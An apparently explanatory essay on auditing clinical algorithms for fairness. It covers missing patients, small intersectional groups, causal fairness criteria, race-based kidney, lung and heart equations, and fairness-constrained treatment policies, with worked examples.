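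The apparent bias also depended on the fairness measure. For emergency room costs, the model selected the two groups at clearly different rates, which suggests bias, but its true positive rates were similar for both, which suggests little or none. Both results are possible if high emergency room costs are more common in one group.

Park and colleagues recommend using the outcome closest to the problem, here mental health, and conclude that models built on it unfairly favor white patients. Their recommendation is reasonable, but patients only get psychiatric diagnoses if they see someone who can make them. Black patients had fewer diagnoses on average, and the data can't show whether they had fewer disorders. Estimating how much medication would help each patient would be better still.

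### People who never reach the records

Records that leave people out can make a fair rule look unfair, as in the earlier example of a clinic register, or an unfair rule look fair. Suppose each of two groups has 100 people with severe chest pain and 300 with mild chest pain. Everyone in group 0 goes to the hospital. In group 1, everyone with severe pain goes, but only 100 of those with mild pain do, because the others can't take time off work.

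One hospital admits 90% of severe cases and 10% of mild ones, regardless of group. Another admits group 0 at the same rates but admits only 50% of severe cases in group 1.

| | Group 0 | Group 1 |
|---|---|---|
| Patients who arrive (severe, mild) | 100, 300 | 100, 100 |
| Admitted by the fair hospital | 120 of 400 (30%) | 100 of 200 (50%) |
| Admitted by the unfair hospital | 120 of 400 (30%) | 60 of 200 (30%) |

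An auditor who compared admission rates would suspect the fair hospital of favoring group 1 and find nothing wrong with the other hospital, even though it sends home half of group 1's severe cases. Comparing equally sick patients would fix this if the records measured severity well. But the auditor would still know nothing about the 200 people who stayed at home, some of whom might have needed treatment.

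Auditors often make the selection worse by discarding incomplete records, as the Columbia audit of bypass surgery did when race was missing. *Biases in Race and Ethnicity Introduced by Filtering Electronic Health Records* (Acitores Cortina, Fatapour and colleagues, 2024) applied 19 common filters to four databases with about 12 million patients. The filters consistently kept a larger share of white patients than of other groups, and in three of the databases they removed Black patients most often. One of the harshest filters was based on how long a patient had been under observation. Such a rule probably removes many people who lose their insurance or change clinics, who are the most important people to include in an audit of access to care.

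### Small and overlapping groups

Dividing patients by race, gender and insurance status together quickly leaves an auditor with very few patients in some groups. Suppose 5% of a hospital's 10,000 patients belong to one racial group, half of them are women and a tenth of those women are uninsured. That leaves 25 patients. If five of them have sepsis and an alert catches four, the true positive rate is 80%, but one more missed case would have made it 60%. The margin of error is roughly 35 points either way. To reduce it to 5 points, the auditor would need about 246 such women with sepsis, which would take records from about half a million patients. Liu and colleagues found that studies of clinical AI fairness rarely considered combinations of attributes.

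*KAISEN* measures this problem using artificial records of 12,000 patients for each of 16 diseases. Its largest gap in error rates, averaging 70 percentage points, was between combinations of race and insurance. But the smallest combination contained only about three patients with the disease, so its true positive rate was mostly limited to 0%, 33%, 67% or 100%. By the paper's formula, a gap would have to reach 102 points for the audit to detect it reliably, but no gap can exceed 100. The team did not test the 70-point gap for statistical significance. With so many tiny groups, the largest gap will often be large even if the model is fair.

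For single attributes, the team used a permutation test. The auditor randomly shuffles group labels among patients with the same outcome, since equalized odds compares only those patients, and recalculates the largest gap. Repeating this 5,000 times shows what gaps to expect if group membership makes no difference. If almost none of them is as large as the real gap, chance is an unlikely explanation.

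A larger gap did not always mean stronger evidence. The racial gap averaged 27 points but was significant for only 11 of the 16 diseases, whereas a 19-point gap by access to food was significant for all of them. The data had five racial groups, and the smallest had only about nine patients with the disease. An 11-point gap by age was never significant, but this doesn't show that the model was fair by age, because the audit could reliably detect only age gaps of 33 points or more. Detecting a 5-point gap with 80% probability would take more than 8,000 patients in each group.

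The team chose how strongly each attribute affected health in its artificial data, so the sizes of these gaps are not evidence about real hospitals. The loss of precision in small groups would occur in any data.

*An intersectional framework for counterfactual fairness in risk prediction* (Wastvedt, Huling and Wolfson, 2022) uses treatment counterfactuals to measure unfairness for overlapping groups when doctors use a risk score to guide treatment. Its permutation test produces a "u-value", which shows how extreme the measured unfairness is compared with what a perfectly fair model would produce. The auditor can also set a threshold for how much unfairness matters. This helps prevent false alarms about small groups, but no test can make up for the limited information in a very small sample. Wastvedt and colleagues add that measuring errors in overlapping groups is not a full intersectional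 analysis in the original sense of Black feminist scholarship.

An audit can also miss a problem if it examines the wrong columns of the record. *KAISEN* includes a check for whether a gap comes from the model's reliance on misleading columns or from errors in the recorded outcomes. The check was correct in all 144 cases when it had the right columns and only one cause was present. When the team gave it unrelated columns in 48 cases where the model was at fault, it returned "no material disparity" in 36 and attributed the gap to errors in the outcomes in the other 12, with no warning. The paper therefore recommends that auditors publish the columns they examined and the smallest gap they could have detected with every result.

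## Do patients gain when a policy is made to satisfy a causal criterion?

Making a policy satisfy a causal criterion doesn't always help patients, and sometimes it leaves every group worse off. Nilforoshan and colleagues proved that the common causal criteria almost always rule out the policies that do the most good, though the loss can be very small. The largest practical trial of a related idea is the removal of race from US clinical tools, because a tool without a race input passes the single-field test for race. Removing race gave some Black patients credit for years of waiting time for a kidney, but the losses from removing it are harder to measure.

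### A constraint that helps nobody

In this invented example, a clinic can give heart scans to 120 of 240 patients. The patients are in two groups of 120, and half of each group has heart disease. The clinic's risk estimates are accurate for both groups but separate the sick from the healthy better in group 1.

Because a scan doesn't change whether someone already has the disease, counterfactual equalized odds and principal fairness both require the clinic to scan the same share of sick patients in each group, and likewise for healthy patients.

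| | Group 1 | Group 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Higher-risk patients, of whom sick | 60, 48 (80%) | 60, 36 (60%) |
| Lower-risk patients, of whom sick | 60, 12 (20%) | 60, 24 (40%) |
| Scans by risk alone (higher, lower) | 60, 0 | 60, 0 |
| Cases found | 48 | 36 |
| Best policy under the criterion (higher, lower) | 40, 20 | 60, 0 |
| Cases found | 36 | 36 |

To match group 2's detection rate of 60%, the clinic has to skip 20 higher-risk patients in group 1 and scan 20 lower-risk ones instead. It finds 12 fewer cases with the same number of scans, and patients in group 2 are no better off.

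A policy is strongly Pareto dominated if every stakeholder would prefer some other policy that fits the same budget. Nilforoshan and colleagues consider stakeholders who agree on which patients would benefit from selection and on who would benefit more within each group. They may disagree about how much extra weight one group deserves. For all of them, an efficient policy has one cut-off per group, where u(x) is the expected benefit of selecting a patient with record x:

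select if u(x) > tₐ, and do not select if u(x) < tₐ

The team proved that for almost every possible distribution of records and outcomes, any policy that satisfies counterfactual equalized odds, principal fairness or path-specific fairness is strongly dominated. The result covers counterfactual fairness, which is path-specific fairness applied to every causal path.

The scan example shows why. Suppose the clinic uses one cut-off per group. For any cut-off it chooses for group 1, it must set group 2's so that sick patients in both groups have the same chance of a scan. The budget then determines group 1's cut-off. With both cut-offs set, the clinic would scan healthy patients in the two groups at equal rates only by coincidence, and a slight change in the patients' risks would make those rates unequal.

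Counterfactual fairness can be even more restrictive. Suppose that a patient with any record might have had any other record in the other group, and that the highest chance of selection for any record is 90%. For a patient with that 90% chance, counterfactual fairness requires the average chance across their possible counterfactual records to be 90% too. Since no record has a higher chance, those records must all have exactly 90%. The same reasoning then applies to everyone else, so the only counterfactually fair policy is a lottery that gives every patient the same chance. If the record also includes age, and race doesn't affect age, the policy may use age but nothing else.

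The care program can use cut-offs of five and three visits instead of a lottery only because belonging to group 1 reduces every patient's visits by exactly two. Nilforoshan and colleagues expect such uniform effects to be rare.

### How large is the loss?

The theorem assumes that the policymaker knows the true benefits and that patients don't cluster at exactly the same expected benefit. It shows that a better policy exists, but not how much better it is.

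The problem can also arise without a limited budget. *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness* (Corbett-Davies, Gaebler and colleagues, 2018) uses the example of diabetes screening, which a health system could in principle offer to everyone. Each person should then get a test if its expected benefit to them exceeds its cost, and stakeholders have less reason to disagree.

Coots, Linn and colleagues give a similar example from lung cancer screening in *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms*. They applied a risk score to data from a US screening trial. With the recommended cut-off of 2%, the score would fail to refer 44% of Hispanic patients with lung cancer, 28% of Asian patients, 13% of white patients and 10% of Black patients. Bringing all four miss rates to about 15% would require cut-offs of 1.1% for Hispanic, 1.3% for Asian, 2.1% for white and 2.3% for Black patients.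 If benefits and harms balance at 2%, these new cut-offs would give some Hispanic and Asian patients scans likely to do them more harm than good, and some Black and white patients would miss worthwhile scans.

In another case, the loss from excluding race was tiny. Coots and colleagues used survey and blood test data from about 18,000 people to build two models of diabetes risk, one with race and one without. The model without race underestimated risk for Asian patients and overestimated it for white patients. Yet the two models led to the same screening recommendation for 94% of people, and using race increased the total benefit of screening by only 0.2%. Most of the people whose recommendation changed were close to the cut-off, where they had little to gain or lose from a test. The estimate assumes that every test costs the same and every detected case brings the same benefit. *Designing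 equitable algorithms* warns that excluding race means poorer treatment for patients in every group. This result is consistent with that warning, but the loss was smaller than the warning suggests.

### Two replies to the theorem

A hospital has to estimate benefits from its records, which may be biased. If it measured need by medical costs, for example, the policy with the highest estimated benefit would underserve Black patients, as the algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues studied did. A fairness constraint could then help, but many constraints rely on the same records, and equalizing error rates in predicting costs would not identify who was ill. Coots and colleagues prefer to change what the model predicts, which is the better remedy if a good measure of illness exists. Without one, the hospital can't tell whether a constraint would do more good than harm.

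Some people also value a fair pattern of decisions across groups for its own sake. The theorem doesn't account for this because it only adds up the benefits to individual patients. A patient in group 2 might object that the clinic finds 80% of the disease in group 1 and only 60% in theirs. The objection is reasonable, but finding less disease in group 1 is a poor response to it, and better tests for group 2 would help more.

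This reply is stronger when people object to the use of race itself. Coots and colleagues accept that using race as an input may stigmatize patients or reinforce the belief that races are biologically different, and they leave open how large these harms are. Even modest harms could outweigh a 0.2% gain.

### One patient and the kidney equation

Doctors estimate kidney function from creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove from the blood. For a man with more than 0.9 milligrams of creatinine per deciliter, the 2009 equation was

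estimated function = 141 × (creatinine / 0.9)^(−1.209) × 0.993^age × 1.159 if Black

Suppose a 50-year-old man has a creatinine level of 3.6. The equation gives an estimate of 18.6 if he is recorded as white and 21.5 if he is recorded as Black. In the United States, a patient who is not on dialysis can start accumulating waiting time for a transplant once the estimate is 20 or lower. This man would qualify only if he is recorded as white, so the equation fails the single-field test.

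A Black patient's estimate fell to 20 only when the estimate without the race factor had fallen to 17.3. If his kidney function was falling by two points a year, he accrued about 16 months less waiting time because of the factor. The 2021 replacement equation has no race factor and slightly different coefficients, and it gives this man 19.7 whatever his race.

Whether the old equation treated him unfairly depends on his true kidney function. Coots and colleagues say that the race factor was meant to make estimates accurate for Black patients on average, and that omitting it makes them appear sicker than they probably are. If so, a white man with the same creatinine level is usually sicker and has a stronger claim to a kidney. They would rather have policymakers openly debate whether to give Black patients more priority than give it through an inaccurate estimate, which could also lead to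 wrong diagnoses and unnecessary treatment. But an average can be far off for an individual, and the factor applied the same adjustment to every Black patient. Adding cystatin C, a protein in the blood, gives roughly accurate estimates for both groups without using race.

### Who gained waiting time?

The Markup's *Is the patient Black?* (2025) reports that the race-based calculation delayed Black patients' access to transplants for years. US transplant centers later had to recalculate these patients' waiting time. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* reports that 109 of 274 eligible Black patients at one center regained waiting time, with a mean of 2.7 years and a median of 1.7. Another 104 lacked the laboratory records they needed, and nine had died.

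Patients who got no time back were more likely to have only recent blood tests from dialysis. Some of them had probably seen a kidney specialist late or not at all, so the correction may have missed the people with the poorest earlier care.

Delco.Today's *Regional Coalition of Health Systems Announces End of Race Adjustments* (2024) credits the change with 63 transplants during 2023 among patients of Philadelphia-area health systems. Recalculating waiting time doesn't create more donor kidneys, so when one patient moves up the list, others wait longer. Black patients gained, which is fair if the old equation had wrongly delayed them, but these figures don't show that more patients survived overall.

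KFF's *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026) reports that a growing number of specialties and institutions are moving away from race-based tools. However, health systems have been inconsistent in adopting the 2021 kidney equation, according to McGovern's *From Equation to Equity* (2026).

### Lungs, hearts and urinary infections

Spirometry measures how much air a patient can blow out. Doctors compare the result with the value expected for a healthy person of the same age, height and sex. The 2012 equations also used race and predicted lower values for Black patients. *Lung Function Trajectory Using Race-Specific vs Race-Neutral Global Lung Function Initiative Coefficients* reports that the American Thoracic Society recommended replacing them in 2023. *Pediatric Pulmonology Year in Review 2024* explains that the new equation is a weighted average of the old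 race-specific ones. It is therefore "race-neutral" only in the sense that doctors use it for everyone.

*Race-Specific and Race-Neutral Equations for Lung Function and Asthma Diagnosis* compared the equations in three large groups of children. For Black children, the race-specific equation predicted 12.9% less air in the first second of blowing out than the race-neutral one. Suppose a Black girl blows out 1.7 liters in that second. If the race-specific equation predicted 2.0 liters, her result would be 85% of the predicted value. The race-neutral equation would predict about 2.3 liters, making her result 74%. A clinic that investigated results below 80% would investigate hers only if it used the race-neutral equation.

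Judged by the new equation, the old one missed reduced lung function in 39% of the Black children. This figure measures how often the equations disagree, not how often the old one missed disease. The evidence of benefit is better for Black children with asthma symptoms, because the new equation found reduced lung function in 2.5 to 4 times as many of them as the old one did. But an equation that predicts higher lung function for Black children will also class more healthy Black children as having reduced function.

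Switching to a race-neutral equation may also harm some patients. *Examining discordance in spirometry reference equations* found that equations without race fit measured lung volumes less well. It suggests that the neutral equation may overdiagnose Black patients and miss 30% of white patients whose lungs hold too little air. However, an equation can predict healthy lung volumes well without being good at identifying sick patients. *Adopting Global Lung Function Initiative Reference Equations Alters Pulmonary Function Testing Interpretation* cites growing evidence that the neutral equation predicts breathlessness, walking distance, quality of life and death at least as well as the old ones. These outcomes matter more to patients than the fit to lung volumes, so on balance the evidence favors the switch.

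The best-known figure for heart disease comes from a study cited by Coots and colleagues. It projected that replacing the older equations, which used race, with PREVENT would make about 17 million US adults ineligible for statins or blood pressure drugs, including a larger share of Black adults than of white adults. The harm may be smaller than this suggests, because the old equations overestimated risk in every racial group and the people affected are probably near the cut-off. The study also used the old cut-offs, and the lower cut-off in the 2025 blood pressure guideline should restore eligibility for some people.

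Another heart tool, a score for patients hospitalized with heart failure, still used race when Coots and colleagues reviewed it. It assigns Black patients a lower predicted risk of dying, which could make them less likely to receive intensive care. The Black patients whose records were used to build the score may have been unusually healthy because they had better access to cardiologists than most. The score could therefore underestimate Black patients' risk at a hospital that mainly serves poor patients.

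Anderson, Shaikh and colleagues (2026), in *A Decision-Theoretic Perspective on Fairness in Clinical Predictive Models*, estimated how removing race from UTICalc affects outcomes as well as predictions. UTICalc estimates the risk of a urinary infection in young children with fever and recommends collecting urine with a catheter if the risk is at least 2%. The 2022 version replaced race with the child's history of infections and the duration of the fever. This change added 27 catheterizations and removed 7 among 112 Black children, while adding 8 and removing 35 among 180 other children.

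Removing race made the tool's detection rates more equal, but the average expected benefit hardly changed, from 0.9504 to 0.9499. The gap in benefit between Black and other children fell from 0.0151 to 0.0068. Anderson and colleagues report that this fall was not statistically significant (p = 0.437) and conclude that fairer predictions did not lead to fairer outcomes. Their conclusion is doubtful because the fall is about three times its reported standard deviation, which would normally make it significant.

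### Equal recommendations in the Oregon data

Other researchers build fairness into the search for a treatment policy. Frauen and colleagues start with the policy's value, the average outcome if everyone followed it:

V(π) = E[π · Y(1) + (1 − π) · Y(0)]

Here π is the probability that the policy treats a person with a given record. The team maximizes V subject to demographic parity, which requires recommendations to be independent of gender. One neural network compresses each record, a second predicts the outcome from the compressed record, and a third predicts the person's gender from it. Training adjusts the first network to make the second more accurate and the third less accurate.

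One paper tested a method on data from Oregon's Medicaid lottery, using it to learn whom to offer coverage so as to reduce each person's medical costs. The paper also tried two other goals, narrowing the gap in the policy's value between men and women and maximizing the value for whichever group does worse.

| Policy | Value for all | Men | Women | Correlation with gender |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unrestricted | 0.137 | 0.101 | 0.165 | 0.129 |
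| Equal recommendations | 0.130 | 0.093 | 0.160 | 0.015 |
| With a smaller gap as a goal | 0.130 | 0.093 | 0.160 | 0.067 |
| With the worse-off group as a goal | 0.131 | 0.100 | 0.157 | 0.057 |

Requiring equal recommendations lowered the estimated value by about 5%, and both men and women did slightly worse. The policy meant to narrow the gap between them didn't do so (the gap was 0.067, compared with 0.064 under the unrestricted policy). The policy meant to help the worse-off group left men no better off than the unrestricted policy did. Many of these differences are within the reported margins of error.

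The result for the worse-off group agrees with theory. Frauen and colleagues prove that when the choice of policy is unrestricted, the optimal policy already does as well as possible for the worse-off group, because it can choose the best option for each group separately. The loss from requiring equal recommendations can also be much larger. In the team's simulated loan data, the best policy with equal recommendations cut one group's value from 0.74 to 0.01.

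### Equal actions and equal outcomes

Treating two groups alike doesn't guarantee equal outcomes. Bian, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Double Fairness Policy Learning*, therefore pursue three goals: equal treatment and equal expected outcomes for people with the same record, and a high overall value. They look for policies for which reducing one kind of unfairness would increase the other, then choose the one with the highest value.

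Sometimes no policy can give two groups both equal treatment and equal outcomes. Suppose a drug improves the chance of recovery from 50% to 80% in men and from 40% to 60% in women with the same record. Doctors who treat everyone could equalize recovery at 60% by withholding the drug from two thirds of the men, but that would help no woman. If they treat the same share of each group, men always do better. Equal treatment can produce equal outcomes only if the group that does better with the drug does worse without it, or if the groups do equally well either with the drug or without it.

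Bian and colleagues tested the method on simulated data, Belgian motor insurance and a training program for entrepreneurs. They report that it improved both kinds of fairness and modestly reduced overall revenue. These tests don't show what patients would lose under the method, and for them a small fall in average value could mean missed treatment.

### When earlier decisions shape later ones

Many treatments involve a series of decisions, and each decision affects the patient's condition when the next one is made. *A Distribution Mapping Approach to Counterfactually Fair Reinforcement Learning* was motivated by PowerED, a 12-week program to reduce opioid misuse. Each week, software chose between a short automated call, a longer one and a call from a counselor. A patient who doesn't get a counselor call in the second week may have a higher pain score in the third as a result.

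The method aims to maximize total reward over time while keeping the chance of each action, at every step, the same as if the patient had belonged to another group, with the same earlier actions and background factors. Because the criterion holds earlier treatment fixed, it would not undo unequal decisions that doctors made before the software was introduced.

The method estimates the counterfactual patient's condition by assuming that patients would keep their rank in the other group. Suppose a pain score of 6 is at the 80th percentile in one group and a score of 8 is at the 80th percentile in the other. The software then receives the pair (6, 8) for either patient and treats them alike. In later weeks, it ranks patients against others with the same previous condition and treatment. This assumption avoids the lottery that Nilforoshan and colleagues describe, because each record has only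 one counterpart in the other group. But no one can confirm from data that a patient would have kept the same rank.

The researchers tested the method in simulations and on data from a digital health program. They also proved a limit on how much less reward its policy can earn than the best policy for the transformed data. That limit doesn't count the reward lost by transforming the data, a step that includes replacing each patient's reward with an average over the groups.

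Suppose two groups are the same size, and counselor calls prevent misuse in 20 of every 100 patients in one group and in none in the other. The method would assign both groups the average effect, 10 cases prevented per 100 patients. If a program could justify the calls only when they prevented at least 15 cases per 100, nobody would get a call, including the patients whom calls would have helped.
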